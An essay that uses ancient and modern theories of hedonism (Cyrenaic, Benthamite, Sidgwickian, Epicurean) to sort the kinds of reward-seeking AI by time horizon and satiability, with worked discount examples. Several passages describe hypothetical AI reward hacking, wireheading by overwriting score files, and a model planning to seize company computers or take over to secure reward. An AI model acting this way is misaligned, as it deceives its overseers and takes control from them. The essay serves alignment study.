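# Momentary and lifetime hedonism in arguments about reward-seeking AI

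## Hedonism as a theory of motive, and reward as its counterpart in AI

Psychological hedonism is the claim that all motivation ultimately aims at one's own pleasure or the avoidance of one's own pain. This old theory of human nature has a close relative in the study of artificial intelligence. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a system's behaviour with a number, the reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Some researchers worry that a capable system trained this way will come to want the reward itself, and will seize power or control of the scoring to get it. Hedonists can disagree about whether people care about the pleasure of the moment, the pleasure they can expect, or the total over a whole life. Arguments about AI often leave the corresponding choice unstated, though it greatly affects what the AI would do.

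### Pleasure as the only motive

Ethical hedonism holds that only pleasure has value in itself and only pain has disvalue, whereas psychological hedonism is about what moves people. Someone could accept psychological hedonism while wishing that people had better motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, asserted both theories at the start of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He described human beings there as subjects of "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure", which he thought determine both what we ought to do and what we will do. Philosophers in this debate use "pleasure" and "pain" broadly, so that pleasure includes relief and contentment, and pain includes boredom and grief as well as toothache.

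The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes a weak version of psychological hedonism from a strong one. The weak version holds that the wish for pleasure often or always has some influence on behaviour, which hardly anyone disputes. Few philosophers now defend the strong version, which holds that nothing else influences behaviour. The worry about reward-seeking AI resembles the strong version.

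The obvious objection to hedonism as a theory of motive is that people want many things besides pleasure. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, pointed out in 1729 that people desire esteem and knowledge, and David Hume added food, fame, power, vengeance and the happiness of others. Each of these is a desire for something other than one's own pleasure, as a hungry man's desire is for bread.

Hedonists reply by distinguishing basic from non-basic desires. A desire is basic if a person has it independently of any thought about what else its object might bring about, and non-basic if the person has it only because of such a thought. The hedonist can then accept that people have all the desires Butler and Hume cite, but claim that these desires are non-basic. On this view, pleasure is the only thing people want without a further reason. They want fame because they think it will please them, and would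 lose interest in it if they stopped thinking so. Because the motive depends on what a person expects, someone who steps under a scalding shower expecting a warm one still acts for the sake of pleasure.

A hedonist can answer apparent counterexamples by supposing that the person expected some pleasure. If a soldier chooses a painful death to save his comrades, perhaps he expected a joyful afterlife, or wanted the half-second of pleasure in being a hero. Some such story is always available, which protects the theory from quick refutation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that its availability does nothing to show that it is true. A single motive makes for a tidy theory, but that is weak support, because one could construct an equally tidy theory in which everybody is always trying to survive, or to improve themselves.

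Psychological hedonism is therefore weak as an account of every human desire. But it clearly describes a possible agent, one with a single basic desire and many non-basic ones, and people fear that reinforcement learning will produce roughly this kind of agent.

### Reward, return and the episode

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. At first it switches the heater on and off almost at random, and the temperature swings wildly. The training process rewards its actions and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Over many attempts, the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold.

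Some actions pay off late. A chess move that wins a pawn may lose the game twenty moves on, so the training process usually credits an action with more than the reward that comes straight after it. It uses the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, often with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 at once, nothing at the next step, and 10 at the step after that. With γ = 0.9 its return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. With γ = 0.5 the return falls to 3.5, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward of 1 counts. With γ = 1 the return is the undiscounted total, 11. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds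 up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

Most tasks do end, and training then proceeds in episodes. An episode is the stretch of actions that share a reward, such as one game of chess or one attempt at a programming problem. Its boundaries can be unexpected. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a model that developers also train to check its own work for mistakes. If the checking earns a separate reward, it is a separate episode from the work. A single reward can also cover work in many transcripts, which then make up one episode.

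Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are usually trained with a simpler arrangement of rewards. In the common practice that Lambert describes, the model writes a whole response and receives one reward for all of it, with no discounting. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from automatic tests of code that the model wrote. With a single reward R at the end and no discounting (γ = 1), every action in the episode has the same return, R. An AI that cared only about the return on its current action would therefore behave exactly like one that cared about the reward for the episode, as Redwood Research notes, and this kind of training would favour neither.

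### From reward to takeover

A reward-seeker is an AI that wants reward, or a high grade, for its own sake. "Wants" is shorthand for a pattern in the AI's choices. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, defines a reward-seeking motivation as one that favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to high reward. Mallen uses this definition to predict behaviour, without claiming that the system has anything like a human desire. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, tests for much the same thing by asking whether an agent would reliably choose the reward without the finished task over the finished task without the reward.

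In the hedonist's terms, this agent has a basic desire for reward, and all its other desires are non-basic. A reward-seeking coding model may work hard at writing programs that run because it believes such programs score well, but it will use a trick instead if that would score better.

The worry about reward-seekers has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards an AI for some of its behaviour, and strengthens whatever in the AI led to that behaviour.
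2. Wanting reward leads to well-rewarded behaviour on almost any task, so the AI comes to want reward for its own sake.
3. An AI that wants reward will secure it by any means it has.

For a very capable AI, "any means" could include wireheading and takeover. Wireheading is getting reward by controlling the signal itself instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure, as when a model overwrites the file that holds its score. Takeover is when AI systems deprive humanity of control over its future. An AI could wirehead without taking over, or it could take over partly to stop anyone from interrupting its wireheading.

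Plato's *Republic* contains an early version of the argument that an agent who wants something will try to secure it. Glaucon imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and argues that anybody who had it would pursue their own ends at other people's expense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an expression of strong psychological hedonism. But knowing that the wearer wants pleasure is not enough to predict what he would do. He will steal a dinner if he cares about having a pleasant evening, but may want to rule the city if he cares about having the most pleasant life he can.

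The step from wanting reward to securing it by any means has the same gap, and in the case of AI the word "reward" is also somewhat ambiguous. In a training run it could refer to several things, including the tests the code passes, the number in the log files, and the number the training algorithm uses to change the network, and these can differ. An AI that wanted a high number in the logs could edit the logs, but, as Mallen observes, this would not help it in training if the algorithm took its number from somewhere else. An AI that wanted a high value for the number the algorithm uses would overwrite that number instead, and would be indifferent to a low score in the logs.

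Timing matters more. The AI might want reward for its current action, for the current episode, or for all current and future episodes. Suppose a model is two hours into a programming task, with one reward due at the end, and sees a way to gain control of the company's computers in a year. If it wants only the reward for this task, the plan is worth nothing to it. If it wants the most total reward it could ever receive, the plan may bring it more than honest work ever would.

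The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the hedonist's goal as a "maximal or sufficient" balance of pleasure over pain, and those are different goals. An AI that sought only a sufficient amount of reward might have no reason to take extreme measures once it had that amount.

### Feeling reward, and wanting it

Pleasure, on most accounts, is something a person feels, while reward is a number in a calculation. None of the arguments about reward-seekers requires the AI to feel anything when the number is high, because wanting reward, in the sense above, is a matter of which actions the AI chooses. The nearest AI counterpart to a human pleasure-seeker is probably what Mallen calls a "wireheader", using the word more narrowly than usual. Such an AI cares about patterns of activity inside its own network that training has tied to success, much as a person might care about feeling happy.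 Mallen expects that it would choose to enter the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user pleasant experiences in place of a real life.

A more serious difficulty, which Turner raised in 2022, is that reward can shape an AI's whole character without making the AI want reward. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that it will be fun to see everyone or that the shop is nearby. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward, so the person comes to like pizza and company more. They would come to want reward itself more only if a thought like "this will activate my reward circuitry" had led them to the meal.

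Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a reward button each time the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Its computations while it works are about rubbish, so the button strengthens those computations. If the AI later learns what the button does, it still has no history of reinforcement for pursuing the button. It also has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it repeatedly would turn the AI into something that no longer cared about rubbish.

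Turner argues that selecting for AIs that get a lot of reward need not produce AIs that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever regularly goes along with it. If the goal in every training task happens to be the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

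The philosopher Garson (2016) had drawn the same distinction for human beings in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*. Inferential hedonism, which is psychological hedonism as defined above, is a theory of what desires are about. On this theory, people's ultimate desires are all about their own pleasure and pain, and they want anything else only because they believe it will bring pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism is a theory of what sustains desires. On this theory, people may have ultimate desires about anything, including other people's welfare, but a desire lasts only if it is in fact associated with pleasure. For example, a monk who never has sex can still want it all his life, because imagining it is pleasant enough to sustain the desire.

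Garson also draws on a rat experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. A rat drinks sugar water, and hours later the experimenter makes it feel sick. The next time, the rat still seeks out the sugar water, but it feels ill on tasting it and quickly stops wanting it. The unpleasant feeling changes what the rat wants even though the rat was never thinking about that feeling.

Reinforcement hedonism is a conjecture about people that further evidence could overturn. The matching claim about an AI in reinforcement learning is close to true by design, apart from whatever the AI learned beforehand, because reward is what strengthens or weakens its behaviour. It does not follow that the AI wants reward, which is the claim that matches inferential hedonism. The three-step argument makes this inference in moving from its first step to its second.

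Turner's objection does not settle the question. Turner grants that some people do care about pleasure for its own sake, and guesses that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. The 2022 essay also concerns only one family of training methods. The pseudonymous writer gwern, whose reply prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. Partly for that reason, Turner has come to think reward-seeking more likely since 2022, but still does not expect it to arise spontaneously. Redwood Research sees early signs of something like it in current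 models.

All of this bears on whether an AI would come to want reward. Someone who doubts that it would can still ask what an AI that wanted reward would do. The answer will depend on which reward it wants and over what period.

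## Three kinds of hedonism: present feeling, expected pleasure and the lifetime total

Hedonists who agree that people want only pleasure can still disagree about how much its timing matters. For a momentary hedonist, only present feeling counts. An expected-pleasure hedonist also counts future pleasure, but gives it more weight the likelier and nearer it is. A lifetime-sum hedonist wants the largest total of pleasure minus pain over a whole life, and counts every moment equally. All three could agree about how pleasant tonight's drinking will be and how bad tomorrow's headache will be, and still disagree about whether to drink.

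The philosophers who developed these positions were often writing about what people should pursue as well as what they do pursue. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who stated the lifetime view most carefully, did not think that people desire only pleasure. But each position also describes a possible agent that always chooses by its standard, and we can ask what that agent would do whether or not any human is like it.

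### The pleasure of the moment

Aristippus of Cyrene, a follower of Socrates, founded the Cyrenaic school of Greek philosophy in the fourth century BCE. His grandson, also named Aristippus, probably worked out most of its theory. None of the school's writings survive. The longest report on the school is in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (*Lives of the Philosophers*), which R. D. Hicks translated into English in 1925. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristippus* warns that Diogenes wrote more than 500 years after Aristippus died and repeated others' claims without regard for how reliable his sources were.

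According to Diogenes, the Cyrenaics thought of pleasure as a smooth motion and pain as a rough one. They counted freedom from pain as neither and compared it to being asleep. They held that pleasure is the end, the thing people want for its own sake. Their evidence was that we are drawn to it by instinct from childhood and, once we have it, "seek for nothing more".

Many hedonists would accept all of that except the remark about being free of pain. The Cyrenaics added that the end is the particular pleasure, such as the pleasure of eating a steak, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cyrenaics*. In their view, happiness is only the collection of particular pleasures in a life, including past and future ones. We want each pleasure for itself, and we want happiness only for the pleasures in it. Nearly every other Greek moral philosopher took happiness to be the highest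 good and argued about what it consisted of.

The Cyrenaics also took little interest in the future. Diogenes writes that Aristippus enjoyed what was present and did not toil for what was not. Athenaeus, another late source, writes that past and future enjoyments were nothing to Aristippus, because the past ones no longer exist and the future ones do not exist yet and are "unclear". *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern* (O'Keefe, 2002) reproduces the passage.

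The best argument for momentary hedonism is probably that pleasure is good because of how it feels, so it is good only while someone is feeling it, and nobody is feeling next week's pleasure. Epicurus, the Cyrenaics' main rival among hedonists, thought that looking forward to a good thing is itself a great pleasure, so next week's pleasure could also be enjoyed now. The Cyrenaics disagreed because they thought the movement in the mind wears out with time.

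The argument shows that a future pleasure is not good yet, but not that pursuing it is pointless, since everything anyone pursues is at least slightly in the future. O'Keefe points out that even reaching for a glass of water involves concern for how things will be a few seconds later. The Cyrenaic present must therefore be a short stretch of time, and a momentary hedonist needs some reason to end that stretch where they do.

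Roochnik (2024), in *The Pleasure of Presence*, makes the position more attractive. Two carpenters might be working on the same house, one bored and constantly checking the clock, the other so absorbed in laying the foundation that the end of her shift surprises her. Roochnik suggests, though he admits this is speculative, that Aristippus found pleasure in this kind of absorption, whatever he was doing. That would explain the stories in which he enjoys an expensive partridge and cheerfully puts up with a tyrant spitting on him. If Roochnik is right, thinking about the future tends to spoil the present. But someone still had to plan the house, and the absorbed carpenter could have done that herself the week before.

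### Why the Cyrenaics disregarded the future

O'Keefe's example of Cyrenaic living is to spend everything on a trip to Las Vegas, after which one will probably be hungry, ill and on the street. Hedonism alone does not justify this. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates describes a hedonist who uses an "art of measurement" to correct for the way near pleasures, like near objects, look bigger than distant ones. Julia Annas, a historian of ancient ethics, traces the Cyrenaics' position to their wish to maximise pleasure, but O'Keefe objects that the hedonist in the *Protagoras* also maximises pleasure, and plans ahead to do it. Something else must explain the Cyrenaics' attitude, and scholars have proposed three main candidates.

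One possible justification for living for the moment is doubt about personal identity. Terence Irwin argues that the Cyrenaics did not believe in a self that lasts through time. If the person who wakes up with the hangover will not be me, I have no more reason to spare him than to spare a stranger. Irwin concedes that no direct evidence shows the Cyrenaics held this view of the self, and O'Keefe adds evidence against it. The Cyrenaics said that happiness exists but is not our end. If they had rejected a lasting self, they should have said that happiness does not exist, since nobody would be there to have it, and they were willing to correct ordinary speech with odd expressions such as "I am being sweetened" for "I am tasting something sweet". Hostile writers also enjoyed repeating the Cyrenaics' stranger opinions, but none of them mentions a denial of the lasting self.

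Another explanation is that planning for future pleasure is self-defeating. Diogenes reports the Cyrenaic view that the things that produce pleasures are often painful, so accumulating the pleasures that bring happiness is very disagreeable. If the future is also unclear, the effort may well be wasted. On this reading, which O'Keefe develops from Voula Tsouna's work, the Cyrenaics did want a pleasant life but thought the best way to get one was not to worry about it. O'Keefe finds this implausible as advice, because people often know what their choices will lead to. The Cyrenaics had more reason than most to think otherwise, since they doubted that we can know anything beyond our own experiences.

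O'Keefe himself leans towards an explanation based on present preferences. Someone wants this drink now, and what is good for them at any time depends on what they want at that time. There is no overall good for their whole life. O'Keefe's father worried less about the cancer he might get in ten years from smoking than about the corns on his feet. Socrates would reply that the father will mind the cancer far more when it comes. The Cyrenaic can accept this and still deny that the father is irrational, because on this view a desire is irrational only if it rests on a false belief, and he may have no false beliefs about cancer. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a similar account of rational choice in the 1980s.

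The main evidence for this reading is a report that the followers of Anniceris, a later Cyrenaic, recognised no end for life as a whole, only a separate end for each action, namely the pleasure it produces. If the Cyrenaics had seen living for the moment as a way to get the most pleasant life, that life would have been their end for life as a whole. The reading also fits their theory of knowledge, since people can know what they want now even if they can know nothing about human nature. O'Keefe thinks the surviving texts provide too little evidence to settle the matter.

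In a later encyclopedia entry, *Cyrenaics*, O'Keefe (2021) also mentions the milder possibility that "live in the moment" was only a rule of thumb. The Cyrenaics advised people to think about future evils in advance to soften the blow, and Aristippus recommended getting an education.

All of these agents would get on the plane to Las Vegas, and an observer could not tell from that one trip which kind of agent had taken it, but they would respond differently to an argument. Someone who thinks planning is self-defeating is a lifetime-sum hedonist with an unusual belief about planning, and good evidence that planning works should turn him into a careful saver. Evidence about consequences would not change the mind of someone who does not want future pleasure, because he may already accept all of it. Someone who doubts that he will exist next year might change his mind if he came to believe in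 a lasting self.

### Being moved now by something later

Momentary hedonism is easily confused with the more plausible claim that only something present in the mind can move a person to act. Bentham, who was a hedonist about motives but not a Cyrenaic, separates the two with an example in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A fire breaks out in your neighbour's house. You think it may spread to yours and burn you, the thought is painful, and you run outside. The pain of being burned is a motive "in prospect", which does not exist and never will if you escape in time. The pain you feel at the thought of burning is a motive "in esse", meaning one that exists now. Bentham holds that this present pain is the motive closest to the act, and that it owes its existence to the motive in prospect.

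If a fire threatens your house, a present feeling of uneasiness moves you to run, but you are trying to avoid being burned in the future. A momentary hedonist would be trying to avoid the uneasiness itself. Running outside is one way to do that, but so is a strong drink, or believing a friend's lie about the direction of the wind. Given a pill that stopped the worry without putting out the fire, a momentary hedonist would take it if that were less trouble than running, while someone who wanted to avoid being burned would run instead.

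Bentham wondered in a note whether the immediate motive for running from a fire is the expectation of being burned or the pain that comes with that expectation, and decided that this was a question of words. But the difference may matter. If a pill removed the pain but left you fully expecting to burn, the first answer implies that you would still run, and the second that you would not.

The philosopher Moritz Schlick made a related distinction in *Problems of Ethics* (1930). He proposed that people choosing between imagined outcomes pick the one whose idea is most pleasant to them at that moment. Finding the idea of an outcome pleasant is different from expecting the outcome to be pleasant. A soldier about to die for his comrades may find the thought of their survival more bearable than the thought of deserting them, although he will be dead and get no pleasure from their survival. Garson's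 monk, who goes on wanting sex because imagining it is pleasant, is a similar case.

Schlick's law is therefore about what causes a choice, not what the person is choosing. Every choice a person makes could fit the law even if they wanted the greatest total pleasure over a long life, or something other than pleasure. Even if a present feeling drives every decision, it does not follow that people care only about the present.

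### Bentham's measures of a pleasure

Bentham's own way of counting looks ahead. In chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he writes that the value of a pleasure to a person depends on its intensity, its duration, its certainty and its "propinquity", or nearness in time. To judge an action, one must also consider its "fecundity", the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasure, and its "purity", the chance that it will not lead to pain. One then adds up all the pleasures on one side and all the pains on the other. (If other people matter too, one repeats the sum for each of them.)

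In modern notation, a pleasure of size u that will come with probability p after a delay of t days has the value

p × γᵗ × u

where γ is the discount factor, applied here once a day. Bentham gives no formula, and he does not explain how much nearness should count. Using the same factor for every day is the simplest way of filling the gap.

Bentham thought he was describing what people already do when they see their interests clearly. An estate in land is valuable because of the pleasures it can bring and the pains it can prevent. Everyone agrees, he writes, that it is worth more the longer the owner will have it, the more certain he is to get it, and the sooner he will get it. This is a strong point in favour of expected-pleasure hedonism, since it matches how people treat property without requiring them to be reckless or perfectly far-sighted.

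But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, only a pleasure's intensity and duration matter in themselves for the person who has it. The other measures, including certainty and nearness, are not features of the feeling and bear on whether the pleasure will arrive. Certainty fits easily into this scheme. If an evening out is equally likely to be delightful or cancelled, then over many such evenings it brings half as much pleasure as one that is sure to go ahead, so it makes sense to count it as half.

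Nearness is harder to justify. A concert next year will sound as good when it comes as a concert tonight. Bentham's example of an estate does not help much, because an heir who has to wait twenty years for his land will have fewer years left to enjoy it, and may die before he gets it. Those are reasons to expect less pleasure from the land, not reasons to value a pleasure less because it comes later. To test whether nearness itself matters, we would need an estate certain to bring the same enjoyment later as now, and it is not obvious that a clear-sighted buyer would pay less to receive it later.

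A theory of what motivates people, though, should include how near a pleasure or pain is. O'Keefe's father minded his corns more than his cancer, and a theory that ignored nearness would describe him badly.

### The lifetime total

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), Sidgwick describes the egoist's goal as the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain that the agent can attain, with pleasures valued in proportion to how pleasant they are. He argues that a mere difference between earlier and later is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. This is one of the few moral principles he considered self-evident, and he found it in the ordinary notion of prudence. A person may still prefer a present pleasure because a later one is less certain, or because they will be less able to enjoy it.

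The case for counting all days equally is that every moment is present when it comes. On Monday, a person who favours the present prefers a small pleasure that day to a large one on Friday. On Friday the same person, with the same attitude, wishes they had waited. Each judgment looks reasonable on the day it is made, but the two conflict, even though neither pleasure has changed. Someone who counts all days equally avoids this conflict and ends up with more pleasure.

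Using a lifetime total has some less comfortable consequences. According to the philosopher Skelton, one of the intuitions Sidgwick relied on is that a greater amount of pleasure is preferable to a smaller one even when it consists of less intense pleasures. Enough mildly pleasant afternoons will therefore outweigh the best day of a person's life. One more pleasant afternoon also raises the total, however high it already is.

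Sidgwick saw a deeper difficulty for egoism. An egoist, who cares only about his own happiness, can ask a utilitarian, who counts everyone's happiness equally, why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. But Sidgwick writes that the egoist must then face a similar question: why give up a pleasure now for a larger one later? The question is especially awkward for followers of Hume, who deny that a permanent self exists and think of a person as a series of feelings. Why should one part of the series care more about another part than about any other series? Sidgwick did not pursue this, because people do not ordinarily think they need reasons for looking after their own interests.

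In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that the prudent egoist is impartial about time but partial about people. When the utilitarian brings up another person's pain, the egoist replies that it is not his. When the egoist brings up next year's pain, the momentary hedonist can similarly reply that it is not happening now. An egoist who thinks it matters who feels a pain therefore has to explain why it does not matter when. He can be attacked both by people who think he should be impartial about people too and by people who see no reason to be impartial about time.

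The natural defence is that next year's pain will be mine, and that this is a deep fact in a way that a date is not. Parfit denied that the fact is so deep. In his view, psychological connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character tie people to their later selves. These connections come in degrees and generally weaken over the years. If he is right, a person could reasonably care somewhat less about a distant future self because the connections to it are weaker. That would make discounting reasonable again, but the discount would depend on how much the person changes, not on how much time passes.

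Parfit thought some patterns of concern were irrational. He imagined a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will feel just as bad when it comes. He has no false beliefs, so the Cyrenaic defence of O'Keefe's father should apply to him too, yet he seems plainly irrational. This counts against the view that a desire can be criticised only for the beliefs behind it. A momentary hedonist has to say that the difference between now and later is less arbitrary than the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday. Perhaps it is, since we always act in the present.

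Whichever side is right about what is rational, the challenge matters for describing agents, because an agent could want its own pleasure now without wanting its own pleasure later.

### Epicurus and the limit of pleasure

Epicurus (341–271 BCE) planned for a whole life, giving up a pleasure if it led to greater pain and accepting a pain if it led to greater pleasure. He thought people want their lives as a whole to be pleasant, and that such a life is happiness. He advised his followers to avoid towns and markets, because luxuries create desires that are painful and hard to satisfy.

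Epicurus thought the highest pleasure was freedom from pain in the body and trouble in the mind, so he did not try to accumulate as much pleasure as possible. His view of pleasure and time appears in the *Principal Doctrines*, forty short sayings preserved by Diogenes Laertius. The eighteenth states that once the pain of want is gone, bodily pleasure only varies and does not increase. A hungry person gains by eating bread, but someone who has eaten enough bread gains only variety from cake. The nineteenth states that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time, if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. According to the twentieth, the flesh behaves as if pleasure had no limit and required endless time, but a mind that understands the limit can make a life complete without endless time.

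The eighteenth doctrine limits how good any moment can be, which a lifetime-sum hedonist could accept without changing his plans very much. If no day can be worth more than 10, then a hundred perfect days are worth 1,000 and two hundred are worth 2,000, so he will still want the second hundred. The nineteenth doctrine is the one that removes the reason for wanting more time.

Many people find that doctrine hard to believe, since two contented days seem better than one. An Epicurean can answer that a contented person lacks nothing, and that to want more days is to feel a lack again. That answer fits the view that pleasure is freedom from want, but anyone who thinks pleasure is a positive feeling that comes in amounts will see no reason to accept it. The Cyrenaics held the second view and mocked the Epicurean ideal as the condition of a corpse.

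Epicurus also seems to need an explanation for why he plans at all, if a complete life gains nothing by continuing. The best answer is probably that pain still matters. A man who is content today gains nothing from another contented year, but as long as he expects to be alive, he has a good reason to protect his contentment by planning to avoid a year of toothache.

### Two ways to spend a week

A numerical example shows how much these agents differ. Suppose someone must choose today between two options for the coming week. Option A brings +10 pleasure today, then −3 on each of the next six days. Option B brings +1 on each of the seven days.

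A momentary hedonist compares 10 with 1 and picks A. A lifetime-sum hedonist finds that A comes to 10 − 18 = −8 and B comes to 7, and picks B. For an expected-pleasure hedonist who is certain about the outcomes and discounts by γ a day, the six later days together have the weight

S = γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶

so A is worth 10 − 3S and B is worth 1 + S. The two are equal when S = 2.25, which happens when γ is about 0.725.

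| Daily discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 10 | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 7.05 | 1.98 | A |
| 0.72 | 3.36 | 3.21 | A |
| 0.73 | 3.12 | 3.29 | B |
| 0.9 | −2.65 | 5.22 | B |
| 1 (every day counts equally) | −8 | 7 | B |

So an expected-pleasure hedonist may make the same choice as either of the others, depending on a discount factor that Bentham never specified. An agent with a factor of 0.72 gives tomorrow nearly three-quarters of the weight of today, but still picks A, as an agent that does not care about the future would.

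Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the six bad days after A are only a risk, and those days will otherwise be neutral. If the chance of the bad days is p, then A is worth 10 − 18p to a lifetime-sum hedonist, which is more than 7 whenever p is below one in six. A fixed chance of dying each night also reduces the value of later days, exactly as discounting does. Even someone who counts every moment equally would pick A if that chance were above about 27.5 per cent. This is why the Cyrenaic remark that the future is "unclear" is hard to interpret. A person who thinks the future very uncertain and a person who does not care about it may make all the same choices until the first one learns that the future is more certain than they thought.

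The example simplifies the Cyrenaics' view by assuming that a momentary hedonist compares amounts of pleasure. Diogenes reports their view that no pleasure is more pleasant than another, which would leave a strict follower with no way to prefer 10 over 1, although he also reports that they ranked bodily pleasures far above mental ones.

### How far ahead, and how much is enough

Epicurus and Sidgwick's egoist would both choose B, but they would disagree if the offer changed. Suppose that someone who already has option B can accept 2 units of pain today in exchange for another seven days at +1 after the week ends. The lifetime-sum hedonist accepts, since he gains 7 and loses only 2. A momentary hedonist refuses, because the pain comes today and the extra days do not count. Epicurus also refuses, assuming that B's days are already free from pain and trouble. He does consider the extra days,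 but he thinks they would add nothing to a life that is already complete, so they would not make up for the pain.

The two who refused choose differently when faced with a threat. If accepting −2 today would prevent six days of −3 later in the week, Epicurus accepts it to avoid 18 units of pain, but the momentary hedonist still refuses.

An agent's choices depend on how far ahead it looks (its horizon) and, separately, on whether its want is satiable. A want is satiable if a limited amount satisfies it, so that more adds nothing or almost nothing. Sidgwick's egoist and Epicurus both have long horizons, but only Epicurus has a satiable want. Momentary hedonists, whose horizon is short, can also differ in this way. One will always take a present pleasure of 20 over a present pleasure of 10, however good the 10 already is. Another is satisfied with 10 and does not look for the 20. Aristippus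 may have been more like the second. In one of Diogenes' stories, the tyrant Dionysius offers him a choice of three courtesans, and he takes all three as far as his porch and then lets them go.

An agent can also have enough pleasure by one measure but not by another. Someone satisfied with 10 units of pleasure a day may still want as many such days as he can get, and go to great lengths to live longer. Someone satisfied with 1,000 units over a lifetime will stop caring about extra days once he reaches that total. To predict what a satiable agent will do, we need to know whether the limit applies to each moment or to the lifetime total.

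## The same three kinds in reward-seeking agents, with a worked example

Each of the three hedonists has a rough counterpart among AIs that want reward:

| Hedonist | Reward-seeker | What the reward-seeker counts |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary | Episode-bounded | Reward in the current episode |
| Expected-pleasure | Discounted | All future reward, with later reward counting for less |
| Lifetime-sum | Cumulative | The total over all the time it could receive reward |

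The match in the second row is nearly exact. An expected-pleasure hedonist values a pleasure at p × γᵗ × u, and a discounted reward-seeker values a future reward the same way. The main difference is the unit of delay. People discount by the day or the year, whereas reinforcement learning discounts by the step, which lasts as long as one action. With a factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps. That is about a minute for an agent that acts every second, and more than two months for one that acts once a day, so we can't tell from the discount factor alone whether an agent cares about next year. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) treats short-sightedness in calendar time as a separate property. Many AIs that seek high scores may not care what happens years from now, because nothing that far away ever affected their scores in training.

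The third row leaves open which copies' reward counts. This question seldom arises for people, because each person has one life and one stream of feelings, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. A cumulative reward-seeker might count only the reward that reaches the copy making the decision, or it might count the reward that reaches every copy, which is a far larger total.

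The first row fits worst, because an episode lasts longer than a moment. A model with two hours to write a program, and a single reward at the end, will spend the first hour on groundwork for the second. It gives every part of the episode equal weight, as Sidgwick's prudent egoist does with every part of a life. An episode-bounded reward-seeker is therefore a lifetime-sum hedonist whose life lasts one episode.

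Comparing the AI to a dying person makes it seem a little more reasonable than it is, because the dying person has no tomorrow to ignore. The AI may know that it will be running tomorrow and still not care about tomorrow's reward. In that respect it is more like Parfit's man who does not care about what happens to him on future Tuesdays. It cares fully about reward up to a certain time and not at all about reward after that, so its behaviour depends heavily on where the cutoff falls.

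### Where an episode ends

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The "intuitive episode" is any natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers call an episode and give reward at the end of. The "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to plan. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because later events could not have influenced any change to the model.

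The two often coincide, but not always. Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. Whatever happened yesterday, taking the 1 raises today's total by 1, so an agent that cares only about today always takes it. An agent that always gives gets 10 every day after the first, so a cumulative reward-seeker gives, as does one with a daily discount factor above 0.1.

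In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested what training teaches simple agents in such a case, and Carlsmith reports the results. Agents trained by a basic policy-gradient method, which directly strengthens the actions that led to high reward, learned to take the 1. The method gives an action no credit for leaving the next day's agent in a good position, so the incentivized episode in this case was the day.

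The researchers set Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, to ignore reward from future episodes. Surprisingly, two of the five agents whose results Carlsmith reprints still learned to give almost 90 per cent of the time. Carlsmith's explanation is that an agent in the habit of giving usually starts the day with the 10 earned by giving yesterday. Because it receives that 10 on days when it also gives, its estimate for giving goes up and the habit can sustain itself, even though today's gift earns it nothing today.

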